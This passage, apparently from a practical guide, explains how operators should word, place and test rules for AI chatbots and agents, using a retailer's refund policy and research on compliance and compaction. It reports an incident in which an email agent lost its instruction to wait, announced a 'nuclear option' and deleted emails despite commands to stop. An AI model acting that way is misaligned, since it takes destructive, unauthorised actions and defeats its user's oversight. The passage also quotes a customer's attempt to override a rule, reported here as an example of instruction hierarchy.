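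An operator can ask the model to decide whether a rule applies before it answers. When Gemma-4-31B had to write out its labels first, its leakage score on the same cases dropped from 9.44 to 1.83, but its score for using suitable preferences also dropped, from 8.23 to 6.81. Stephan and colleagues had found a similar trade-off when they asked Mistral-7B to reason about whether the feedback applied. The change in out-of-scope replies fell from 0.503 to 0.246, but the in-scope score fell from 0.677 to 0.402. If the manager's chatbot keeps refusing refunds for cracked frames, she could try this, but she should check that it still refuses the undamaged sofa. She would also need to keep the model's reasoning out of the reply.

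### How much the condition should cover

The manager can make the condition too narrow as easily as too wide. "If a customer wants to return an undamaged sofa after 45 days" fits the conversation she found, but the model may not extend it to an armchair after 60 days.

Some evidence favours precise rules. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a software team that added rules against mistakes its programming agents had made. The early rules were broad and the later ones precise, and the agents followed the precise ones more reliably. But the team didn't compare broad and precise versions of the same rule, and it had more practice by the time it wrote the later rules.

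In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave different sets of rules to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, and counted how many of 58 bug-fixing tasks it solved. With ten rules about tools and process, such as fixing the root cause if a test fails, it solved 37 (63.8 per cent). With ten rules about software architecture, which apply all the time, it solved 31 (53.4 per cent). The result favours rules with a condition, but chance could easily account for a difference of six tasks.

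A condition can be precise without listing exact words. Murty and colleagues also tried turning their conditions into search patterns, but in the test with "weird" food the patterns had no effect, because the test sentences mentioned pizza or tacos and not "food". A model can recognise that pizza and tacos are food. So the manager should write "reports a defect" and let the model recognise that a wobbling leg is one, perhaps adding a couple of examples if it needs them.

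### Exceptions and reasons

Anthropic staff have had to add exceptions to rules that were too absolute. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu said that when the team reviewed Claude Code's system prompt, it found a few instructions that were right only about 90 per cent of the time. One told the model to always verify a change to the part of a program that users see, which may be unnecessary when someone only wants a quick change to a line of text.

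The new wording is that testing the server usually doesn't show what users will experience, so the model should run the program after larger changes. Wu criticised this version too, because it doesn't define a large change and small ones may also need testing. She recommends asking how a well-intentioned person could misinterpret an instruction. A new employee told only "Never offer a refund after 30 days" might turn away the customer with the cracked frame, or someone who returned a sofa on day 20 and asks on day 40 where the money is. The second case has nothing to do with defects.

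No list of exceptions will be complete, and the people who write a rule often find the gaps only after it is in use. This apparently happened to xAI, which added "even when asked" to its rule about Grok's identity. A catch-all such as "unless a refund is appropriate" would cover every case, but the chatbot would have to decide what is appropriate, which is how it came to promise the refund.

Giving a reason for a rule may help the model handle cases the author didn't foresee. If the rule explains that the 30-day limit is for customers who change their minds, the model has some basis to treat a sofa that arrived in the wrong colour differently. Shihipar told Willison that the team now tries to give the model more context and fewer instructions. But the team changed several things at once and cut the prompt for its newest models by 80 per cent, so his account doesn't show how much the reasons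 helped. A vague reason could also do harm, since "We want customers to be happy" would give the model grounds to grant almost any refund.

### Examples and emphasis

According to Shihipar, models from around the time of Opus 4 needed many examples in their prompts, but removing them was "extremely helpful" for Opus 4.8 and newer models, because the model was more creative than the examples. This surprised Willison, who had been telling people to include examples. Anthropic still uses the full prompt with its older models.

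The retailer should be careful about copying this. It may be using an older or cheaper model, and it does not want creativity in a refund policy. An example can also show where a boundary lies, such as that a customer may get a refund in the third month for a wobbling leg but not for having gone off the fabric. Lu and colleagues suggest that their models did better at choosing between prepared replies because the choices made it explicit that the models could set the preference aside. Two contrasting examples in a rule might have a similar effect, but that is a guess.

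Writing NEVER in capitals after a chatbot breaks a rule does not clarify when the rule applies, and it may make the chatbot apply the rule too widely. None of the experiments described here compared capitals with ordinary letters. But in the tests by Yoon and colleagues, models that applied more of the suitable preferences tended to apply more of the unsuitable ones too, and switching on a model's reasoning mode increased both. If emphasis makes a model more likely to follow a rule in general, the model will probably refuse more refunds on cracked frames as well as on undamaged sofas. Wu's team moved away from emphasis when it replaced what she summarised as "always verify, verify, verify".

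### Whether to write "do not"

People often correct AI systems by adding prohibitions. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites a survey of 99 practitioners by Cai and colleagues, in which 78 per cent of developers reported changing rules to correct AI errors, most often by appending prohibitions. The respondents used programming tools, but the manager who tells a chatbot "never" to do something is acting on the same impulse. The evidence on whether prohibitions work is contradictory.

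The best evidence for prohibitions comes from Zhang and colleagues. They started with 18 rules for Claude Code, removed them one at a time, and measured the effect on 35 programming tasks. The agent did worse without three of the rules, all of them prohibitions, and better without four others, all of them positive instructions such as "follow the existing code style". The other 11 made little difference. Removing the most useful rule, which told the agent not to restructure unrelated code, lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points.

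This is weaker than it sounds. The researchers counted a rule as helpful or harmful if removing it changed the success rate by more than 5 points, so a difference of two tasks out of 35 was enough. The pattern disappears with a cutoff of 10 points, and they call the evidence suggestive. They also tested each rule alone on 17 tasks that the agent could usually solve. When given only the rule against installing new software packages, one of the three helpful prohibitions, the agent failed 4 of the 17 tasks, compared with about two expected by chance. This tied for the worst result of any rule.

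It is also unclear how much the content of the rules mattered. In another part of the study, the agent solved 63.8 per cent of the tasks both with carefully chosen rules and with rules picked at random from other people's projects, against 50.0 per cent with no rules. The researchers counted how many tasks the agent solved, not how often it obeyed the rules, whereas a support manager mostly wants to know whether the chatbot will stop making a certain promise.

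Anthropic's staff have come to nearly the opposite view. Shihipar told Willison that his team now uses fewer "do not do this" instructions, because Claude reacts to them very strongly and gets confused if a user later asks for something that conflicts with them. In Willison's summary, lists of don'ts can make the latest models' results worse. The team based its changes on internal tests, which the interview doesn't describe in detail. Both findings may be right, since Zhang and colleagues tested Opus 4.6, while Shihipar was talking about Opus 4.8 and later models. A few well-chosen prohibitions may also be useful even if a long list of them is not.

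Prohibitions can also fail because they mention what they forbid. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied what small models do after a tool call fails and the software records the failure in the transcript. When the models had four possible next actions, the average probability of repeating the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Telling the models not to repeat the call did not reduce the repetition. Gumaan attributes 83 per cent of the effect to the models having the text of the failed call available to copy. Replacing that text with a description of the failure removed 76 per cent of the effect.

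The largest of these models had 1.7 billion weights, far fewer than the models behind most commercial chatbots, and a larger model may well follow the same instruction. Still, the precaution takes no extra work. If the chatbot has been telling customers "Good news, you're eligible for a full refund!", the manager should describe that mistake in her rule instead of quoting it.

Positive instructions can fail too. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi instructed his agents to estimate one to five minutes for routine tasks, but when he tested this rule on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model kept overestimating. He ran only three trials with the rule and three without, so this evidence is largely anecdotal.

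For the retailer, the more practical problem with a bare prohibition is that it leaves out what the chatbot should say. A chatbot that may not promise a refund still has to answer the customer, and it might offer store credit that the shop doesn't give. The manager can avoid this by adding what the chatbot should do instead.

### The retailer's rule, rewritten

The version of the rule that the manager tried at the outset, "Do not promise a refund on an undamaged item after 30 days", is better than the one with "never", but it draws the line in the wrong place. A sofa that the customer's dog has chewed is damaged without being defective, so this rule doesn't cover it. The policy depends on defects, and the rule should too. Assuming that the retailer has decided to count both periods from delivery, she could write:

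> If a customer first asks to return an item more than 30 days after delivery and reports no defect, do not promise a refund. Explain that the 30-day return period has ended. This limit does not apply to defects. If the item proves defective within 12 months of delivery, follow the policy on defective goods. If you cannot tell whether the customer is describing a defect, ask before answering about a refund.

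This is a little over 400 characters, so it fits even in Ada's 500-character box. The table compares what the two wordings require if the chatbot takes them literally.

| Customer's situation | "Never offer a refund after 30 days" | Rewritten rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes the fabric on day 45 | No refund | No refund, with an explanation |
| Dog chewed the armrest; asks on day 45 | No refund | No refund, with an explanation |
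| Frame cracks in the eighth month | No refund, which is wrong | Policy on defective goods |
| Returned the sofa on day 20; asks on day 40 where the money is | No refund, which is wrong | Rule does not apply |
| Writes on day 60 that a leg "isn't right" | No refund, which may be wrong | Ask what is the matter with it |

The word "first" is there for the customer who is still waiting for the money on day 40. It is easy to overlook, so if the chatbot gets that case wrong in a test, the manager should give the case its own sentence. The rule also depends on the model receiving the policy on defective goods, and it could still conflict with another rule, such as one that gives loyalty-scheme members 60 days. The longer wording requires the model to make a judgement that the blunt one did not, so it may let through a few refunds that "never" would have stopped. The manager will have to test both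 versions to find out how many.

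## Choosing where the rule is stored and when the model reads it

The manager at the furniture retailer has worded her rule and now has to decide where to put it. The obvious place is the system prompt, but she could also add the 30-day limit to the returns article, save a correction to the one bad conversation, or have the software give the model the rule only when a customer mentions a return. Her choice determines which conversations the model reads the rule in, and the model could stop reading it there without anyone noticing.

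| Where the correction is | When the model reads it | Main cost | How it fails unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Before every reply | Competes with every other rule | Loses influence in a long conversation |
| Reference document | When the search returns that passage | Someone has to keep the article right | The search returns another passage |
| Memory of past corrections | When a question resembles a stored one | A search for every question | The search finds nothing, or the wrong correction |
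| File for certain tasks | When the software or the model decides the task has begun | Someone has to define the task | The file never loads and the chatbot carries on |
| Reminder | When a program detects a certain situation | Programming | The program misses the situation |
| The conversation itself | After somebody types it | None to set up | It is missing from the next conversation, or from a summary of this one |

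### In every input or only in some

A rule in the system prompt needs no trigger and costs little. The refund rule is about 100 tokens long. If the retailer's 10,000 conversations a month average five replies each, the model reads the rule 50,000 times, or 5 million tokens. At an assumed price of $2 per million, that is $10 a month. Some providers also discount text that stays the same between calls. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026), which describes an open-source programming agent called OpenDev, puts this saving at about 88 per cent for the part of the prompt that the provider can reuse.

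The larger drawback is that, as Bui argues, irrelevant instructions dilute the ones that matter, and the problem grows as the operator adds rules. OpenDev therefore keeps its instructions in separate, mostly short files, some with conditions attached. Before the agent starts, a program checks the conditions, leaves out the files that don't apply, and joins the rest in order of priority. For example, the instructions about Git, a system for tracking changes to code, load only if the agent is working in a folder that uses Git.

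If one of these files is missing, OpenDev skips it and starts anyway. That is sensible for a programmer who doesn't want the agent to crash. But if the retailer had a similar setup and somebody misnamed the refund file, the chatbot would keep serving customers without a refund rule.

A reference document can fail in a similar way. Suppose the 30-day limit is only in the returns article and a customer asks, "Can you collect the sofa next week?" The search may return the delivery article instead, leaving the model without the limit. The manager should still put the limit in the returns article, because customers and staff read it too, but she can't count on the model receiving it whenever it matters.

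### A memory of past corrections

A correction memory stores each correction with the question the chatbot answered wrongly, and retrieves it when someone asks a similar question. Ada's coaching feature appears to work this way. Two early papers, *Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) and *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022), tested the idea on models that now seem primitive.

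Madaan and colleagues used GPT-3, which often misunderstood what a question was asking for. Their method has four steps:

1. A user asks, "What word is similar to good?" GPT-3 answers "wood", and says that it has given a homophone, a word that sounds alike.
2. The user explains that "similar to" means "with similar meaning". The system stores the question together with this feedback.
3. Someone later asks, "What word is similar to surprised?" The system searches its stored questions for the closest match.
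4. If the match is close enough, the system adds the old feedback to the new question. GPT-3 now answers "amazed".

In this example, GPT-3 outputs an interpretation of the question, and the user only has to notice that it isn't what they meant. They don't need to know the right answer.

To find the closest match, systems of this kind usually turn each question into a long list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compute

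$$s_i = \frac{e(x)\cdot e(x_i)}{\lVert e(x)\rVert\,\lVert e(x_i)\rVert}$$

where $x$ is the new question, $x_i$ is a stored one and $e$ is the conversion into numbers. The score $s_i$ is close to 1 if the two are much alike. The system takes the stored question with the highest score and uses its feedback only if the score reaches a threshold.

The share of questions that GPT-3 understood correctly rose from 37 to 98 per cent for questions about the meanings, sounds and uses of words, and from 77 to 90 per cent for scrambled words. The researchers also tried a simpler approach, filling every prompt with as much recent feedback as would fit. That reached 80 per cent on the word questions and 91 per cent on the scrambled words, so searching was much better on the first task but no better on the second. The longer prompts cost about three times as much.

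These gains overstate how well the method works, because the users were simulated and each task had only five types of question, so a handful of corrections could cover nearly everything. Ethical judgements, such as whether it is acceptable to run a blender at 3 a.m., were harder. GPT-3's score on these rose from 48.3 to 60.0 per cent when the feedback named a moral category, such as harm, and from 34.4 to 45.2 per cent when the feedback was a general principle in free text.

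Tandon and colleagues worked on a model that lists the steps towards an everyday goal. For a trip to see an alligator, it allowed driving to the zoo before getting into the car. A user would reply, "Get in a car before driving", and a separately trained model would turn this into a specific edit. When the feedback was about the same list being corrected, the system produced exactly the expected edit 38 per cent of the time, compared with 3.5 per cent without feedback.

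Reusing old feedback on new lists was less successful. The researchers made 72 variants of earlier lists, for example by replacing a bus with a train. The system repaired 5 of them exactly without feedback and 12 with feedback recalled from memory. It repaired 16 with feedback written for each variant, so the memory search did not cause most of the remaining failures.

### Missed and misapplied corrections

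A correction memory can miss a case it should cover. Madaan and colleagues give the example of filling in a false time sheet at work and telling your parents you are studying when you are at a party. Both are lies to someone in authority, but they share almost no words, and standard search methods struggled with such pairs. The researchers did better by training a model to guess what feedback a new situation would need and then searching for that guess, which raised the score on the free-text task from 38.5 to 45.2 per cent.

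The search can also retrieve a correction that belongs to another case. One person wrote that they had looked up an ex-girlfriend on Instagram and felt great because she was less pretty than before. The system retrieved feedback about looking at someone's social media, and GPT-3 labelled the behaviour good. The expected answer was that it is bad to judge people by their looks. In a sample of GPT-3's misunderstandings on this task, 18 per cent came from irrelevant feedback like this, and about another 15 per cent came from feedback that was only partly relevant.

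Both errors could easily happen at the furniture retailer. If the manager saves her correction with the 45-day-old sofa, the search might not find it when a customer writes, "We've had the settee since Christmas and never taken to it." It might also fetch the correction for a customer who wants to return a sofa with a cracked frame. Raising the threshold would prevent some wrong matches but cause more misses. Tandon and colleagues had reason to set theirs at a strict 0.9. When they deliberately supplied irrelevant feedback, exact repairs fell to 3 per cent, slightly below the rate with no feedback.

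From the customer's side, a missed correction looks just like a model that ignored its instructions, so the manager has to check the trace.

Some later systems write the corrections themselves and do without the search. In *SCOPE* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025), a model reads the record of an agent's work after an error or a completed subtask and writes a guideline. The system then decides whether the guideline is useful only for the current task or for later ones too. All the lasting guidelines go into the prompt, so a failed search can't leave one out. This is practical because the system keeps no more than ten per subject area, merging or deleting the rest.

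On GAIA, a test of 165 research tasks that call for several tools, the share of tasks solved rose from 32.73 to 56.97 per cent. On a set of expert-level exam questions, the share solved rose from 14.23 to 38.64 per cent. But the largest single gain on GAIA, 10.91 points, came from developing two prompts side by side and counting a task as solved if either one succeeded. A support chatbot gives the customer one answer, so the 13.33-point gain before that step better reflects what the stored guidelines achieved.

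### Reminders at the moment of need

OpenDev at first relied entirely on its system prompt. Bui describes a system prompt that tells an agent to run the tests after every edit. The agent does so for the first few turns, but after 20 tool calls it has stopped, even though the instruction is still in its input. Bui saw this consistently in sessions of more than 15 tool calls and attributes it to the model giving more weight to recent text.

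OpenDev now adds a short reminder just before the model's next step when a program detects one of eight situations, such as a failed tool call that the agent hasn't retried, five or more file reads in a row, or an attempt to finish with items left on the to-do list. In the last case, the reminder lists the unfinished items. An early version used only a general "try again" reminder after any error, and recovery improved substantially once OpenDev had specific advice for six kinds of error.

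Some of the early reminders appeared at every step, and the agent began to loop, responding to the reminder repeatedly instead of continuing the task. Bui then limited the agent to at most two reminders about unfinished items and three about recovering from an error, and made several others appear only once. After that, the software accepts the agent's decision, even if the list is still unfinished.

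Bui gives no compliance figures, but Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report related figures in *AgentTether*. Their agents retried customer-service tasks they had failed, with a correction at the start of each new attempt. Immediately after the correction, agents were following it in 99 per cent of 173 attempts. By the fifth tool call, they had not yet broken it in 71 per cent of attempts, and by the thirteenth, in only about half.

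Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the correction weakens. The figures don't establish this, because an attempt that broke the correction once counted as a failure from then on, so the success rate could never rise. With a constant 5 per cent risk at every step, only 51 per cent of attempts would still be following the correction after thirteen steps ($0.95^{13} \approx 0.51$). Their banking tasks provide better evidence for reminders. When the software also intervened during the new attempt, the agent completed about 10 more of the 83 tasks it had originally failed.

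The retailer could add the refund rule itself as a reminder whenever a customer asks about a refund on an order more than 30 days old. Somebody would have to program this, and the reminder wouldn't appear if the program didn't recognise the customer's request. Most refund conversations are also much shorter than the sessions in which Bui saw instructions lose their effect.

### What survives compaction

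In a very long conversation, an instruction can disappear during compaction, when the software replaces earlier messages with a summary to fit the context window.

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described losing an instruction this way in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an agent running on her Mac mini, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks in a test inbox, according to Goldman (2026) in Fortune. Her real inbox was far bigger. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her explanation that its size triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction".

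The agent started deleting emails. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot in which it announced a "nuclear option" for everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only that it attempted to delete emails, despite repeated commands to stop.

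Yue herself blamed compaction, but she wasn't certain. When someone suggested that another instruction had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted every such instruction she could find but might have missed one.

An experiment makes her explanation more plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a similar inbox and instruction to an agent running on an open model from OpenAI. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted user told it to continue, without approving any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had lost the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions. Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, which is still high given that the agent had just read the instruction.

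Wang and colleagues then tested other instructions, summarisers and kinds of conversation, and found that the summaries kept 17 per cent of the instructions on average. Summarisers focus on what the agent needs to continue, such as the goal, the progress so far and the next steps, and an instruction like "Don't act until I tell you to" is none of these. When the researchers extracted such instructions separately and attached them to the summary, more than 90 per cent were kept.

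A rule is usually safer in the system prompt than in a user message. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studies OpenCode, an agent program that compacts long conversations into summaries. After each compaction, OpenCode restores the full system prompt and adds the summary to it, but rules in the user's first message survive only if the summary repeats them. In one test, an agent had to rebuild a piece of software under three rules against cheating, all given in the first message. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

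Yet an operator who checks only whether the agent finishes its tasks would probably miss the loss. For the two models with the largest context windows, Salle and colleagues found that task scores barely changed when they forced compaction earlier, and so more often. The agent could still reread its files to see what it was building, but the rules had been only in the compacted context. In records of real programming sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

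Corrections added partway through a conversation, such as a reminder, a recalled correction or a message from staff, run the same risk unless the software adds them again. Few refund conversations will get near 100,000 tokens, the point at which Wang and colleagues triggered compaction in the inbox test. But the retailer should find out whether its platform shortens conversations sooner, and what it puts back afterward.

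### Whose instruction prevails

Where a correction is stored can also affect how much authority it has when instructions conflict. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. "Developer" here means a company that builds on OpenAI's models, so the retailer would count as one.

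Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then operators, then users, though this isn't a strict ranking. Claude should treat an operator's message much like one from a fairly trusted employer, and follow an unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it. Users keep some protections whatever the operator writes. For example, Claude should tell them what it can't help with and should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

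So a customer who types "ignore the 30-day limit" should not be able to override a rule in the system prompt. The same rule has less authority in a help article, because both companies want their models to treat instructions inside documents and search results as information, not orders. The article should therefore state the policy ("You can return an item within 30 days of delivery"), and commands to the chatbot should go in the system prompt.

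A model can break a rule given at any rank, and a higher rank doesn't always make it more likely to comply. OpenDev sends its reminders as user messages, which rank below the system prompt, because Bui found that the agent followed reminders noticeably more often in user messages than in system messages.

The order of authority also can't settle a conflict between two of the operator's own rules, such as a 30-day limit for everyone and a 60-day limit for loyalty scheme members. Both rules have the same rank, so the manager has to add the members' 60-day exception to the 30-day rule.

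## How often models obey written rules

A chatbot will sometimes break a rule in its system prompt, even when the rule is well worded and conflicts with nothing else there. The manager at the furniture retailer has such a rule and wants to know how many customers will still get the wrong answer. Researchers have measured how often models obey written rules, though mostly on tasks unlike hers, and the rates vary widely with the task and the number of rules.

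### One rule and many customers

If a chatbot follows a rule in 98 per cent of the conversations to which the rule applies, it will break the rule in 400 out of 20,000 such conversations. The furniture retailer is much smaller, but if 100 of its customers a month ask for a refund after the 30-day limit, at the same rate the chatbot will promise about two of them a refund that the shop doesn't want to give.

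If a chatbot breaks a rule in 2 per cent of runs, a quick trial will probably miss the problem. The probability that eight independent runs all comply is $0.98^8 \approx 0.85$. Even if the chatbot breaks the rule in 10 per cent of runs, the probability is still 0.43.

Violations can cluster, so assuming that they are independent can overstate how reliably a chatbot obeys a rule. The chatbot might obey the rule with every customer who writes "sofa" and break it with every customer who writes "settee". Eight runs of the "sofa" question would then all succeed, and the tester would miss the failures with "settee". Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, describes a test by Dong and colleagues in which a model gets credit for a task only if it solves several close variants of it, such as a paraphrase. GPT-5's score dropped the least, but it was still 18.3 per cent lower than under ordinary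 marking. The largest drop was 61.8 per cent.

Compliance also depends on the task and the model. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, gave Claude Code a rule that takes no judgement to follow. It had to begin every function (a named block of program code) that it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the rule, the agent added the comment to none of 1,669 functions. With the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added it to 84.4 per cent of functions when making a new button, but to only 45.1 per cent when reworking an existing sidebar. With identical instructions, Sonnet 4.6 complied 67.7 per cent of the time and the more expensive Opus 4.6 complied 54.9 per cent.

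A high compliance rate can also have little to do with the rule. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, asked models for trip advice, product descriptions and explanations of code, and left some requirements out of the prompts. In 41.1 per cent of cases, the models still met an omitted requirement more than 98 per cent of the time. Suppose the retailer's chatbot correctly refused 90 of 100 late refunds before the manager wrote her rule, and now refuses 98. Its compliance rate is 98 per cent, but the rule has corrected only eight of the ten errors.

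### Following a company's whole policy

The refund rule is one line of a longer policy, and an agent with tools has to follow the whole policy while completing a task. Tau-bench (Yao et al., 2024) tests this. A language model plays a customer with a goal, and the agent talks to the customer, looks up records and makes changes, all under a policy written in ordinary language. According to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training such agents, the retail part has 1,000 fictional orders, 15 tools and 115 tasks, including returns and exchanges.

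*Counsel* (2026), a study of how to evaluate agents, explains that a program grades the agent by comparing the shop's database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in. The test also checks that the agent gave the customer any required confirmation, such as a price. An agent that pays out a forbidden refund therefore fails, but one that only promises the refund might pass, because a promise doesn't change the database.

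An average score hides how consistent an agent is, so researchers who use tau-bench often report pass^k, the chance that all of $k$ attempts at the same task succeed. If the agent attempts every task $n$ times and succeeds $c_t$ times at task $t$, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \frac{\binom{c_t}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $T$ is the set of tasks. For each task, the fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only successes. With six successes in eight attempts and $k = 2$, there are 28 possible pairs, of which 15 contain two successes, so the task contributes 15/28, or 54 per cent.

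Two agents can have the same average success rate and very different values of pass^k. If an agent has an 80 per cent chance of success on every task, it will succeed eight times in a row on only 17 per cent of them. Another agent might always succeed on 80 per cent of the tasks and always fail on the rest, for a pass^8 of 80 per cent. The second agent is much easier to correct, because its failures recur whenever someone repeats the task, so an operator can find them and see whether a new rule helps.

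In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) ran recent models three times on each task in the English tau-bench and in their Japanese version. The table shows the average percentage of successful attempts for some of the stronger models, after the researchers corrected a fault in the original scoring.

| Model and language | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, English | 87.3 | 81.3 | 85.1 |
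| Qwen3.5-397B, English | 86.7 | 88.9 | 98.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Japanese | 84.7 | 83.0 | 90.9 |
| Claude Fable 5, Japanese | 90.7 | 84.5 | 99.4 |

Yano and colleagues don't report pass^k, but the average limits what it can be. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 81.3 per cent in English retail, so its pass^8 there could be anywhere from 19 per cent, if every task carries the same risk of failure, to 81.3 per cent, if the model always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at the others.

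A model can fail a task without breaking any rules, so a score of 81.3 per cent doesn't mean that the model broke the policy in the other 18.7 per cent of conversations. About a tenth of the original airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some of them, the customer's instructions didn't say which of several payment cards to use, so the agent could only match the expected answer by luck. Before the researchers repaired six of the airline tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on them 27.8 per cent of the time in English, compared with 95.1 per cent on the 41 tasks that needed no repair.

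The simulated customer can also cause a conversation to fail. The open model GLM-5.2 failed 63 of 342 Japanese retail conversations, and a judge model attributed 23 of those failures to the agent, 36 to the simulated customer and 4 to the test itself. By that count, the agent was at fault in under 7 per cent of conversations, and some of those faults may not have involved the policy.

The scoring fault, by contrast, inflated some scores. Tau-bench treated an empty reply from the agent as a technical problem, tried again, and left the conversation out of the results if the problem persisted. This hardly affected the strong models, but the small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.3 per cent on the airline tasks under the old scoring and 28.7 per cent once empty replies counted as failures. An operator comparing cheap models by their published tau-bench scores should check how the tester counted empty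 replies.

### Over a long conversation

Bui's programming agent stopped running its tests after about 20 tool calls, although the instruction to run them was still in its input. Measurements suggest that models also stop following instructions in conversations, but only once the conversations get long.

*SEQUOR* (2026) took constraints from real conversations, such as a preferred style or a limit on length, and measured whether models still followed them as a simulated conversation went on. By Kutomanov's account, accuracy fell by more than 11 per cent over 50 turns with one constraint, by more than 38 per cent with several at once, and by more than 40 per cent when the user introduced them one after another. When a constraint was replaced partway through, accuracy returned to its original level, but it then declined faster.

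A judge model decided whether each answer complied, and Kutomanov points out that it wrongly rejected 11.5 per cent of correct answers, about as much as the whole decline with one constraint. A constant error rate would lower the score equally at the start and the end, so it couldn't produce a decline by itself. An error rate that rose in longer conversations could, and Kutomanov says the published data can't rule that out. The much larger declines with several constraints are harder to attribute to judge error.

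*ComplexIF* (2026) found no evidence that models do worse as conversations grow from 4 to 10 user turns. The share of tasks that models solved rose by 0.53 percentage points per additional turn (95 per cent interval roughly −0.4 to +1.4). The true trend could easily be zero, but a loss of more than about 2 points over the six extra turns is unlikely. Performance also did not decline consistently as more turns passed since the user had stated a constraint.

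The two results are compatible because one test stops at 10 turns and the other runs to 50. If the retailer's conversations average five replies, the shorter test resembles them more closely. The manager has more reason to worry about the few customers who argue for an hour.

In McMillan's experiment, the odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6 per cent with each further function that the agent wrote in a session. At that rate, a rule with 80 per cent compliance at the start would have 69 per cent ten functions later. The decline varied widely between tasks. The agent showed no overall decline while building login features. While building an analytics dashboard, it marked 98 per cent of the first few functions in component files (the reusable parts of a page), 66 per cent of those in the middle of the session and 14 per cent of those near the end. McMillan noticed this pattern while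 analysing the data and had not planned to test it, so it needs repeating.

Restating the rules late in the input may help. In a 2024 test by Epstein and colleagues, users asked questions about images and added requirements along the way. Kutomanov recounts that compliance fell from 81 per cent at the first turn to 64 per cent at the twentieth, but that repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised it by an average of 22.3 percentage points. Part of the difficulty was finding requirements scattered through the conversation. Rules in a system prompt are already in one place, so repeating them would probably help the retailer less.

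### When the customer wants what the rule forbids

Nobody using McMillan's programming agent wanted it to leave out the comment, but the retailer's customer wants the refund and may ask for it three times.

Tau²-bench, the successor to tau-bench, includes tasks in which the agent must refuse a request that breaks the policy, according to *PolicyGuide* (2026). Success on these tasks depends on what the agent wrote as well as on the database. But an overall score combines them with tasks in which the agent should do what the customer asks, so good results on ordinary requests can hide weak refusals. In a hypothetical test where a fifth of the tasks call for a refusal, an agent that handles 95 per cent of ordinary requests correctly but refuses only half of the forbidden ones would score 86 per cent.

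Other researchers test agents against customers who set out to manipulate them. These studies give no compliance rate for honest customers who are disappointed and keep asking, which must be the most common kind of pressure on a refund rule.

Better evidence exists on how models respond to customers who misstate a fact. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models a long fictional reference text and asked questions that contained a mistake, such as whether a certain star was 500 thousand kilometres wide when the text gave its width as 412 thousand. The models hardly ever agreed with the mistake. The highest rate for any combination of model, text length and format was 8.3 per cent (5 of 60 answers). Failing to answer was far more common. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 89.6 per cent of these questions when the text was about 128,000 tokens long, near the limit of what it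 could read.

So a customer who writes "You give 60 days, don't you?" will probably not persuade the chatbot to agree if the correct period is in its input. But this is a mild test, because Eliav's imaginary user asked once and had nothing to gain from the answer. McMillan also cites an experiment in which formal ranks, such as the priority of the operator's instructions over the user's, did not reliably control models, and claims of authority or expertise had more influence. A customer who says she used to run the shop's returns desk might therefore be more likely to persuade the chatbot than one who only pleads.

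The manager can measure separately how often the chatbot follows the rule with customers who accept the first refusal and with customers who keep asking. If most customers give up quickly, a combined rate would look reassuring even if the chatbot often broke the rule for those who persisted.

### Why many rules are harder than one

Operators usually give a chatbot more than one rule, and even if it almost always follows each rule, it may still break at least one in many of its answers.

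Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, define the two measures that matter here. Let $s_i^j$ be 1 if answer $i$ follows rule $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. For $m$ answers and $n$ rules, the average compliance per rule is

$$\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_i^j$$

and the share of answers that follow every rule is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n} s_i^j$$

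When an answer's score is the product of its scores on each rule, breaking one rule reduces the score to 0. If a chatbot follows each of 20 rules 98 per cent of the time and the violations are independent, it follows all 20 in $0.98^{20}$, or 67 per cent, of its answers. With 40 rules, the share falls to 45 per cent, although the average per rule is still 98 per cent.

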